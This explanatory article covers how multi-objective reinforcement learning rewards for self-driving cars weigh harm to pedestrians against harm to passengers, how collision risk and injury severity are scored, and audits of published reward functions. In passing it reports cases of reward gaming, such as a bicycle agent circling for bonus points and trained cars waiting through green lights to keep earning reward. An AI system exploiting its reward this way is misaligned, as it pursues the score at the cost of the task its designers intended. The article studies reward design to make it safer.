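# Weighting Harm to Pedestrians and Passengers in Self-Driving Cars Trained by Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

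## How does a car trained on rewards come to make moral trade-offs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. Researchers use it to teach self-driving cars when to brake, how fast to go and how much room to leave. They decide what earns and loses points, and the car learns how to behave from its score instead of following a written rule for each situation. When the score covers the safety of more than one person, such as a pedestrian crossing the road and a passenger in the car, it also determines how much danger to one the car will accept to protect the other. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a variant that scores each concern separately until someone chooses the weights, which are numbers that set how much each concern counts. Choosing the weights is partly an engineering decision and partly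 a moral one, and the two are hard to separate.

### Learning from a score

Many times a second, a car in training observes a state (its own speed and position, the lane, the traffic light, the people and vehicles nearby) and takes an action, such as braking or moving half a metre to the left. The traffic around it changes, and the car receives a reward, a number that scores that step. The car's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey by Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, explains that no expert tells the learner which action was right. The car has only the reward to learn from, so it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know.

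The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive, and training changes the policy bit by bit to push the expected return up. Most designs also shrink rewards that come later, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a technical setting that also affects safety. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a collision five seconds ahead counts at about 60 per cent of its full size. With γ = 0.9, it counts at about half of one per cent, so a car trained that way has almost no incentive to slow down for a danger that far off.

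A policy can only be the best one for a given reward. Kiran and colleagues recall an experiment in which extra points, meant to speed up learning, led a bicycle-riding program to turn in circles, which kept it upright but never got it to its goal. In a car, the same mechanism affects other people. If the reward subtracts one penalty for danger to a pedestrian and another for delay, then some amount of saved time makes up for some amount of danger, even if nobody worked out the exchange rate beforehand.

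### Where the policy sits in the car

In the standard layout that Kiran and colleagues describe, cameras, radar and laser scanners feed a perception module, which turns their signals into a map of lanes, free space, vehicles and pedestrians. A planning stage uses the map to choose a motion, and controllers convert that motion into steering, throttle and braking. The learned policy usually operates in the planning stage, so errors in perception affect its decisions. When it accounts for a pedestrian's safety, it relies on an estimate of where the pedestrian is and where she will be in two seconds.

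In Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), for example, the policy outputs three numbers: how far to the side the car should be, how fast it should go, and how much time it has to get there. A path planner fits a smooth curve to these targets, and two conventional controllers follow the curve, one for speed and one for steering. Any moral choice in such a car therefore takes the form of a sideways position and a speed. Other designs train one model to go straight from raw sensor input to driving actions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on such systems, still identifies the reward function as the decisive influence and describes it as specifying safety, efficiency and comfort for the learner.

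### Ordinary driving

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars began with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit are rare. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the ethical decisions in driving lie mostly outside such crashes, because a car must constantly put a value on dangerous actions and each choice distributes risk among the people on the road. Li and Okhrin agree, and point to decisions about following distances, busy intersections and yielding to pedestrians, whose effects add up.

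Choosing a speed beside parked cars involves a moral trade-off. Driving past a 200-metre row of them at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves the passengers about ten seconds, but nearly all of the added danger falls on pedestrians who step out between the cars.

Passing distance works in a similar way, except that the car moves danger from one person outside it to another. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which covers training data and models for driving, includes an annotated scene with a cyclist near the right kerb and parked cars and a three-wheeler on the other side. The recommended decision is to shift slightly right within the lane and adjust speed. This gives the three-wheeler more room and the cyclist less. Under the annotation, the car may do this only while the gap to the cyclist stays wide enough, and it should wait behind the cyclist if the car, cyclist and three-wheeler would all meet at the same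 point. Waiting protects everyone but delays the passengers, so delay is a third factor to weigh.

An instruction to drive as safely as possible must specify whose safety counts, because a manoeuvre can be safe for the car and bad for someone else. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planning based on risk from the automated vehicle's standpoint with planning that balances the risks of all road users. Minimising risk from the vehicle's standpoint can raise the risk to others. Balancing everyone's risks lowered the total risk the most but put the car at slightly higher risk, which the paper finds consistent with how human drivers behave.

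### A list of scores instead of one

A single reward combines all this into one number, which hides the individual parts. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review written from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) use the self-driving car to explain why one might want to keep the parts separate. In their example, the car can no longer avoid an accident, and the safety of its passengers conflicts with that of nearby pedestrians.

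In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the car receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one reward for each objective its designers score it on, such as pedestrian risk, passenger risk or delay. The return is also a vector, calculated by adding up the discounted rewards for each objective separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces single-number returns, which can always be ranked, but one vector can be better than another on pedestrian risk and worse on passenger risk. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learner then has no complete ranking of policies, and so nothing definite to maximise.

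Designers usually restore the ranking by scalarization, which means any rule that turns the list into a single number. The simplest rule is the weighted sum:

u(r) = w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Here r is the list of rewards and w is the list of weights, which are zero or positive and add up to 1. Fixing the weights turns the problem into an ordinary single-reward problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

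Deschamps and colleagues work through a small case. A passenger who is short of money, not in a hurry and prone to back pain gives speed a weight of 0.1, saving money 0.5 and comfort 0.4. The car approaches a speed bump. Braking scores −0.4 for speed, 0.4 for cost and 2.1 for comfort. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are

- braking: 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1
- accelerating: 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−1) = 0

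so the car brakes. Give the same car a passenger in a hurry, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and braking comes to about 0.43 and accelerating to 2.2. The bump is the same and the six scores are the same, yet the car now speeds up. Nothing much hangs on it while the loser is somebody's back. The arithmetic does not change when one of the entries is the safety of a person outside the car, who did not fill in the weights.

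Designers can also put off choosing the weights. Vamplew and colleagues explain that when the weights are unknown or likely to change, the learner can produce a set of policies, each the best for some scalarization, and somebody can pick one when the system is in use. Pathare (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, does a version of this for trucks, with safety, energy cost and driver cost as the objectives. A single policy takes the weights as an input, alongside the truck's observations, so the truck can change driving style without retraining. It is convenient that an operator could adjust the weight on safety between trips, but slightly alarming that they could lower it.

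### The Pareto front, and an example

A policy can be ruled out, whatever the weights, if another policy dominates it, meaning that the other does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, so improving any of them on one objective means getting worse on another. Switching from a dominated policy to one that dominates it leaves nobody worse off, but any choice among the policies on the front leaves somebody worse off than a different choice would have.

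The following example and its figures are invented. A pedestrian steps out from beside a parked van while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. The car brakes fully in every case, so it only has to choose where to steer. The planner gives each of three manoeuvres one risk score for the pedestrian and one for the passenger. Each score is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. How to put a number on harm is a separate problem.

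| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian risk | Passenger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve towards the truck | 1 | 9 |
| Swerve halfway | 6 | 6 |
| Hold the lane | 9 | 1 |

Swerving towards the truck gives the passenger a risk score of 9 and the pedestrian a score of 1. Swerving halfway gives both a score of 6, and holding the lane gives the passenger 1 and the pedestrian 9. Switching between any two of these manoeuvres lowers one person's risk and raises the other's, so no manoeuvre dominates another and all three lie on the Pareto front. A fourth manoeuvre that scored 7 for both would not be on the front, because swerving halfway is better for both people.

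Picking one of the three is the first step that requires comparing harm to the pedestrian with harm to the passenger. A weighted sum is one way to pick, but it cannot express every preference a person might have about such cases.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a component that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. Its reward is a weighted sum of 0.3 times a basic safety term and 0.7 times a term learned from human judgements about which of two manoeuvres was more ethical. A third term, for explicit moral rules, is switched off by default. On test scenarios, the trained policy chose the casualty-minimising action only 42.5 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to raters preferring self-sacrifice to minimising casualties. However, there were only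 two raters and 200 scenarios, and swerving left minimised casualties in half of the scenarios, so a policy that always swerved left would have done about as well or better. The experiment shows that a weighted reward can be used to train a policy for such cases, but it is very weak evidence about what people want from a car.

### How much work joins the two fields

In 2024, Deschamps and colleagues called the literature joining multi-objective reinforcement learning and ethics "still very limited". They sorted thirteen multi-objective methods by four properties they thought an ethical learner should have: attention to the user's preferences, the ability to adapt when values change, compliance with norms, and regard for other agents. No method had more than two. They could name only two test environments that put ethics first, a gathering game and a simulated electricity grid.

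*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a wider review from the same year, found a similar pattern. It searched for papers published before 4 January 2024 and listed thirteen under multi-objective reinforcement learning. (It gives the total number of papers reviewed as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so the share is uncertain.) Output had risen since 2020 and peaked in 2023. Most of the examples did not involve driving. The motion-planning tasks included a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is unethical and a game about putting rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other players. Most of the algorithms were described without specifying who had decided what counted as right.

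By mid-2025, multi-objective modelling was "a popular choice" for giving a learner a moral dimension, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommended it because it keeps ethical trade-offs visible. Later papers address several of the open problems from the 2024 review. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues returned to adapting to changing preferences in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves from the preferences of one user to those of whole societies. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) compared a weighted sum with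 three other training methods over 183 training runs, a far more careful test than most earlier ones. They used a survival game in which violations included killing harmless creatures and felling too many trees.

Driving researchers have adopted reward vectors mainly because single-number rewards are hard to tune. *EvaDrive* (2025) looks for Pareto-optimal driving plans across safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules. The truck study and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* use similar lists, and in all three, safety is a single entry. Such a vector can show how much time or energy the car gives up for safety, but not whether it trades pedestrians' safety for passengers' or the reverse, because both groups share one score. Li and Okhrin come closer by using a separate cost signal for the risk to everyone involved and training on recorded traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists,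 but the learner still receives that risk as a single total.

So the case that opened the 2024 review, in which passengers are weighed against pedestrians with a separate score for each, remains less studied than the growth of the two fields around it would suggest. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a survey of ethical reinforcement learning, finds that the older complaint about sources still applies to several approaches, which do not make clear where their moral values come from.

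## How is harm to a person turned into a number?

The truck example started from finished risk scores. A real system has to calculate them many times a second, for people whose next movements it can't know for certain. It usually predicts where everyone will be over the next few seconds, calculates the probability that the car will hit each person, estimates how badly a collision would injure them, and multiplies the two.

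Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates harm while the car drives. It generates many candidate paths, calculates the risk to every road user on each one, and uses those risks to choose a path. Li and Okhrin reused the planner's harm formulas for reinforcement learning. They calculate harm only during training, to produce the cost signal, and the trained policy acts on its observations alone.

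### The probability of a collision

For each future moment, a predictor gives each road user's most likely position and a covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions the road user might deviate from that position. Geisslinger and colleagues get both from a neural network. Li and Okhrin use such a network for vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they add random noise to the path the person actually followed in the recording. During training, their cost signal therefore uses more accurate information about where a pedestrian is going than would be available to any car on the road.

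Li and Okhrin then calculate the collision probability in two stages. They draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the car and another around the other road user, and check whether the two overlap when everyone is at their expected position. If they don't, the probability for that moment is zero. If they do, the second stage measures how far apart the two positions are, in units of the prediction's uncertainty instead of metres. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

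D = √((p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ))

Here p is the car's planned position, μ is the other road user's expected position and Σ is the covariance matrix. The chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom converts the distance D into a probability, P = exp(−D²/2). Suppose a pedestrian's expected position is 2 metres from the centre of the car, in the area the bonnet would cover. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction, D is 2 and the probability is about 14 per cent. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, D is 1 and the probability is about 61 per cent.

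So once the boxes overlap, a less predictable pedestrian gets a higher risk score. A planner that added up the probability inside the car's outline would give that pedestrian a lower score, because a wider spread moves some of the probability off the car. Oddly, the first stage also gives zero risk to a pedestrian whose expected path just clears the car, however uncertain the prediction is.

In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a collision by covering each vehicle with several overlapping circles. This guarantees that the estimate is never too low, and the method runs fast enough to use while driving. They object to common alternatives because formulas tuned to one set of data may not carry over to other situations, a single circle is a poor outline of a car, and random sampling takes a lot of computing.

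### The severity of the injury

Geisslinger and colleagues put harm on a scale from 0 to 1 with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays low at first, climbs, and levels off near 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury graded 3 (serious) or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which goes up to 6. Δv is the change in the person's velocity caused by the collision. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the position and steepness of the curve, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The researchers fitted the constants to data from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database. They used one curve for people inside vehicles and another for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them.

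The velocity change depends on who is heavier:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The square root is the closing speed of parties A and B, where α is the angle between their directions of travel. The fraction divides that speed between them according to their masses, and the lighter one gets the larger share. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also uses conservation of momentum to relate each vehicle's velocity change to the masses, assuming for simplicity that the two vehicles move together after the impact.

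Multiplying P by H gives a risk for each moment, and the planner needs a single figure for the whole path. Both designs take the maximum:

R = max over time of (P × H)

Adding up the scores for each moment would count the same collision repeatedly, since a car that would hit a pedestrian 1.4 seconds from now would probably still be touching her at 1.5 seconds. Taking the maximum avoids this but ignores duration. A cyclist with a car close behind him for the whole planning period scores no higher than one who is in the same danger for a tenth of a second.

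Geisslinger and colleagues treat the risks from different road users as independent and combine them as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, but only for the self-driving car itself, because its planner lacks the same information about everyone else.

### A pedestrian and a truck

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s. The table also includes a collision between the same car and a 15,000 kg truck at a closing speed of 20 m/s. The harm values use the constants Li and Okhrin list (c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177), with speeds in metres per second and no adjustment for impact area.

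| Collision | Person | Δv (m/s) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | Pedestrian | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| Car and pedestrian | Car passenger | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Car and truck | Car passenger | 18.2 | 0.22 |
| Car and truck | Truck driver | 1.8 | 0.02 |

In the first collision, more than four fifths of the estimated harm falls on the pedestrian. Even if a designer weights the two people equally, harm to the pedestrian therefore provides most of the car's incentive to avoid this collision. The pedestrian's share is smaller than one would expect from the masses, because the curve assigns a harm of about 0.01 even to a person whose velocity does not change.

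Swerving into the truck reverses this, because the passenger is now in the lighter vehicle. The car must also now compare the pedestrian's figure in one collision, 0.06, with the passenger's in the other, 0.22. If both collisions were equally likely, equal weights would make the car hit the pedestrian. Li and Okhrin's table gives one set of constants for all road users, so it doesn't account for the pedestrian's lack of protection. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a separate curve for vulnerable road users, which would narrow the gap between the two figures.

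A risk score multiplies the probability of harm by its severity, so readers can't recover either value from the score alone. A 15 per cent chance of a harm of 0.06 and a 4 per cent chance of a harm of 0.22 both give a score of about 0.009.

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead measure severity by multiplying the energy of the collision by a factor for the parts of the vehicles that touch. They set the factors by hand, highest for front-to-side impacts, then frontal ones, then rear ones. This gives one severity for the whole collision, not one for each person involved. Their test cases all involve two vehicles. Without a much larger factor for pedestrians, hitting a pedestrian would count as less severe than hitting a parked car, because at the same speed, hitting a 75 kg pedestrian involves about a tenth of the energy of hitting a stationary 1,500 kg car.

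### Fixed penalties

Many driving rewards don't estimate harm. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest form as a hand-chosen penalty for any collision and zero otherwise. This gives a slow scrape the same penalty as a fast impact with a pedestrian. Some designs therefore vary the penalty with the type of object struck. Li and Okhrin's reward, which they keep separate from the risk cost, subtracts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user.

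Under those figures, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 1.5 times the penalty for hitting a car, whatever the speed. The self-driving car loses 10 points for bumping a stationary car at walking pace and 15 for running over a pedestrian at 50 km/h. It also loses 15 for leaving the road.

Other designs base the penalty on the speed of impact or on damage to the vehicle, which a simulator can report but a real car can hardly measure. Abouelazm and colleagues cite a penalty of the form −x × (v² + 0.5), which grows about ninefold when the speed rises from 5 to 15 m/s. These penalties apply only after a crash, so missing a pedestrian by a few centimetres scores the same as missing her by two metres. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a continuous term for danger, such as time-to-collision, the time left until impact if nobody changes course or speed. A risk estimate serves a similar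 purpose but also accounts for how badly the collision would hurt someone.

### Value choices inside the estimate

The harm formula depends on what its designers decide to count as harm. Geisslinger and colleagues used the probability of at least a serious injury and chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, so a broken thigh and a fatal head injury count equally. A threshold at death would make slow collisions seem nearly harmless, while a lower threshold would give them more weight. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), which fits curves for cars and bicycles to a German accident database, sets the threshold at severe or fatal injury. In one of its curves, the probability of such an injury is above 20 per cent at an impact speed of 20 km/h and almost 80 per cent at 60 km/h.

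The formula also averages over people. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* includes a statistical model of how badly collisions injured pedestrians between 2019 and 2022. The odds that an injury was serious or fatal rather than slight were about 3.3 times as high for people over 75 as for children up to five, and about 2.3 times as high for people aged 66 to 75. *When Pedestrian Crossings Become Danger Zones* (Pavol, Topalis and colleagues, 2025), a study of patients at a Bern hospital, attributes older pedestrians' greater risk to gradual physical changes and existing illness.

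Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and sex, which also keeps the model in line with the law in many countries. Leaving out sex makes little difference, since the odds in the pedestrian study were only about 7 per cent lower for women. Without age, however, the car underestimates the harm to an 80-year-old and leaves her less room than an accurate estimate would call for. Including age would protect her better in ordinary traffic, but if the car had to endanger either her or a younger pedestrian, it would favour her because of her age, which is the kind of judgement the researchers wanted to avoid.

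The formula also ignores the number of passengers. It gives each vehicle one harm value, so a car with a family of four counts the same as one with a lone driver. The 2025 safety framework has a similar gap, because its criterion counts any event with at least one injury of a given severity, however many people are hurt. A car can detect how many passengers it is carrying, but rarely how many are in an oncoming vehicle. Counting only its own passengers would bias the estimate in their favour.

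Geisslinger and colleagues made the left and right impact areas symmetrical to reduce a bias against front-seat passengers in the crash records. The bias presumably arises because the front passenger seat is often empty, so a blow to that side seems to injure fewer people.

### When the prediction is wrong

In a weighted sum, each person contributes weight × probability × harm, and these factors affect the car's choice only through their product. If the car's predictor puts a pedestrian's collision probability at half the true value for every manoeuvre, the car behaves exactly as it would with a correct prediction and half the weight on that pedestrian.

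Much smaller errors can change the car's choice. In the truck example, with equal weights, swerving towards the truck totals 1 + 9 = 10 and holding the lane totals 9 + 1 = 10, so the two tie. If the predictor underestimates the pedestrian's risk by a tenth, the totals become 9.9 and 9.1. With the same weights, the car now holds its lane, which is the manoeuvre that endangers the pedestrian most.

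There are reasons to expect such errors for pedestrians in particular. According to *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), developers of most pedestrian predictors try to minimise the average distance between predicted and actual positions. By that measure, half a metre of error towards the car's path is no worse than half a metre away from it. Tolksdorf (2026) points to late detection. When a pedestrian comes into view at the last moment, like the one who steps out from beside the parked van, the car has had little time to observe her, so its prediction is likely to be poor. It may then brake or swerve when it shouldn't, or fail to when it should.

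Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the risk model automatically influences the ethical decisions built on it. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, changed the prediction network in that planner, added a term for overall risk to its cost function, and ran the original and modified versions through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that the weight of the new term caused the rise, but because they made both changes at once, the experiment cannot separate the new term's effect from that of better prediction.

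## What do the numbers in a reward function commit the car to?

Anyone who has a reward function can work out the trade-offs it sets, such as how many arrivals offset one crash, by comparing the returns of a few hypothetical drives.

Li and Okhrin penalise a collision with a pedestrian by 15 points and a collision with a vehicle by 10, so one pedestrian collision counts as much as one and a half vehicle collisions. Suppose the car has to choose between a 10 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 16 per cent chance of hitting another car. The average penalties are 1.5 and 1.6 points, so the car scores better by endangering the pedestrian. Li and Okhrin's separate risk cost could still reverse that choice, but nothing would in a design with only the two penalties.

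### The indifference point

Comparing a crash with an arrival takes another step, because one is a loss and the other a gain. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use a method from utility theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. They imagine three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Setting off is a gamble between arriving and crashing, while staying parked is a sure thing. At some probability p of arriving, the gamble and the sure thing have the same expected return:

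G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

G is the undiscounted return of a drive. The crash rate corresponding to this p is the indifference point, where driving and staying parked score equally. A car that crashes more often would score higher by staying parked. Any lower crash rate is acceptable under this reward function, because the car scores higher by driving.

Take a reward of +1 for arriving, −10 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked, with trips of 10 km:

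0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10), so p = 10/11

That is ten arrivals for every crash. The car covers ten full trips and half of an eleventh per crash, or 105 km. Someone who commuted 20 km a day in a car that only just met this standard would crash about once every working week.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. To match that rate, the car can crash about once in 80,000 trips of 10 km, so the penalty has to rise from 10 to about 80,000. The paper also cites one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, which calls for a penalty of about 2,500. Even a designer who only wants the car to match human drivers must therefore decide which drivers and which crashes to count.

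The same reward can also imply different acceptable crash rates per kilometre, depending on trip length. With +1 and −10, the indifference point is one crash per 21 km on 2 km trips and one per 1,050 km on 100 km trips, because the reward fixes an acceptable risk per trip regardless of distance.

A car that stays put does not always score 0, because some rewards subtract points for every second that passes to encourage progress. At 0.1 points a second, a car stuck behind an obstacle loses 10 points in 100 seconds, as much as it would lose by crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such a car may score higher by driving into the obstacle than by waiting behind it.

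### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these tests to papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They reviewed 19, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive, so they wrote to the researchers for missing details. They had enough information to calculate the three returns for nine of the ten.

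In seven of the nine, a drive that crashed halfway scored higher than staying parked. These seven have no indifference point, because even a car that was certain to crash would score better by driving. The other two have one, but even the stricter of them accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Their estimate is rough (they multiplied the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to allow for alcohol), but it would have to be about 2,000 times too low to change the result.

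The test measures how much crashing a reward function allows, and a trained car may crash less than that. One of the nine reward functions also came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues agree that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Still, if read as statements of how a car ought to drive, the other eight all describe driving that nobody would want on a road.

Eight teams in the audit explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched how the car drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way suit the learning algorithm and length of training the team used, and may work badly with others. More importantly for people on the road, a team can settle on a penalty for a crash because it got the car to drive, without asking whether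 the penalty is defensible. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning when watching the car shows designers that they measured the wrong thing, provided they change the reward only to correct that mistake.

### Why designers keep the penalties small

The practical reason for low penalties is that a car drives badly at the start of training, and if the penalty for crashing is too high, it learns not to drive at all. Suppose the car crashes on one trip in five. With a penalty of 80,000, its average score per trip is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 80,000, or about −16,000. Staying parked scores 0, so the car parks, gets no more practice and never improves. At this crash rate, driving scores better than parking only if the penalty is below 4.

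*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) tried a reward that combined progress, time-to-collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. The ratio came from the scoring rules of nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, and the change raised the car's nuPlan score by about 2.5 points out of 100. However, a stationary car gets full marks for everything except progress, and in early experiments in CARLA, another simulator, learning suffered because the car could end up not driving at all. The car avoided this in nuPlan partly because each simulation there starts with it already moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording.

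Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low collision penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example, the penalty can be as high as 999 for a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. The penalty reaches its true value by the end of training, so the lower early penalties no longer affect which policy is best. They also argue that the reward defines the task, and that the task should not depend on how well the learner currently performs it.

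I find no flaw in the principle, but they did not test it, and they list a demonstration among the work still to do.

### Terms that distort the exchange rate

Many rewards also include hints about how to drive, called shaping rewards, which researchers add to the true reward to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used them. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for passing other vehicles, and one penalised it for changing lanes. These hints are usually good advice, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room, so it lowers the effective penalty for endangering the pedestrian.

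A car can also earn points from a hint without doing what the designer wanted. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older driving system whose reward includes points for matching a target speed. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a car keeps earning points while it waits. Some of the trained cars learned to sit through short green lights and wait for the next red light.

Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. One method gives every situation a score and rewards the car for the change in score from one step to the next. Without discounting, a car that drives in a circle back to where it started gains nothing from the shaping. These methods require designers to write the shaping separately from the true reward. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight shaped rewards, and nobody had described that separation for any of them.

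Genuine objectives can also conflict with safety. Abouelazm and colleagues found two papers that penalised hard braking to improve comfort, although a car may need to brake hard to avoid a pedestrian. Passengers do care about comfort, so some trade-off is legitimate, and a sensibly weighted penalty would hardly ever affect whether the car brakes for someone.

Double counting is harder to spot. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 points for any collision, plus 6 for repairs after hitting a truck but only 1 for repairs after hitting a pedestrian. The car then loses 16 points for hitting the truck and 11 for hitting the pedestrian, so it scores better by hitting the pedestrian, only because the repairs are smaller. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting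 the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, and counting the repairs only once.

Interpreting a weight also requires knowing the unit of the term it multiplies. Suppose a designer gives pedestrian risk and delay a weight of 0.5 each, and risk runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a collision and serious injury are both certain. If the designer measures delay in seconds, one second of delay carries the same penalty as that injury. Switching to hours without changing the weights makes the injury equivalent to an hour of delay. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for separate weights, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

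### Training on many weights at once

Some recent designs don't fix one set of weights during training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres using self-play, in which a single policy controls all the road users in a simulation and learns from all of their experience. The reward has nine terms, including reaching goals, collisions, comfort and stopping at red lights. The simulator draws random weights for every road user at the start of each episode. When the policy controls a road user, it receives that road user's weights but not the others'. Some simulated drivers end up cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic.

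One trained policy therefore covers a range of attitudes to risk, and whoever sets the weights after training picks one. For a long test, the researchers chose weights that put safety first, and the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. That is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but the comparison is loose because the test was simulated and the same policy drove the surrounding traffic.

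The researchers still had to manage the trade-offs by hand. They kept red lights in training to ten seconds at most, because with longer waits the car could earn more total reward by driving through, even after the penalty. They also switched off a small time penalty whenever the car was stationary, which made it more likely to wait.

Later work supports the basic method. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the Apple results with other software. The attempt did not match their performance but confirmed that changing the weights produces the intended variety of driving styles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises the weights in training, then fixes them at one "careful-driver" setting for use. Jaeger and colleagues object that having to find that setting brings the tuning back after training. *Beyond Self-Play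 and Scale* (2026) adds that designers must also search for a good range of weights to train on.

Reward functions also still use shaping. The Apple reward is higher when the car keeps to the centre of its lane. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reuses most of the Apple reward's terms and adds a penalty for excessive lane changes, much like the one that Knox and colleagues criticised.

Another option is to rely less on the reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded human driving. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of recordings cut the at-fault collision rate in rule-based traffic from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, but three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent. The reward function no longer sets the whole exchange rate in a car trained this way, because some of the car's behaviour comes from the recorded drivers.

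### CaRL and the indifference test

Jaeger and colleagues instead removed most of the terms. Their reward at each step is

r = RC × (soft penalties) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, and T subtracts 1 more point. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a car early in training does not lose points by setting off. Knox and colleagues discussed the same worry about heavy penalties.

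CaRL's simpler reward worked better with large amounts of data. When the researchers quadrupled the data used in each training update, Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while CaRL's rose from 21 to 38. With much more training, CaRL reached 64. Its pedestrian collision rate on the CARLA benchmark was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach.

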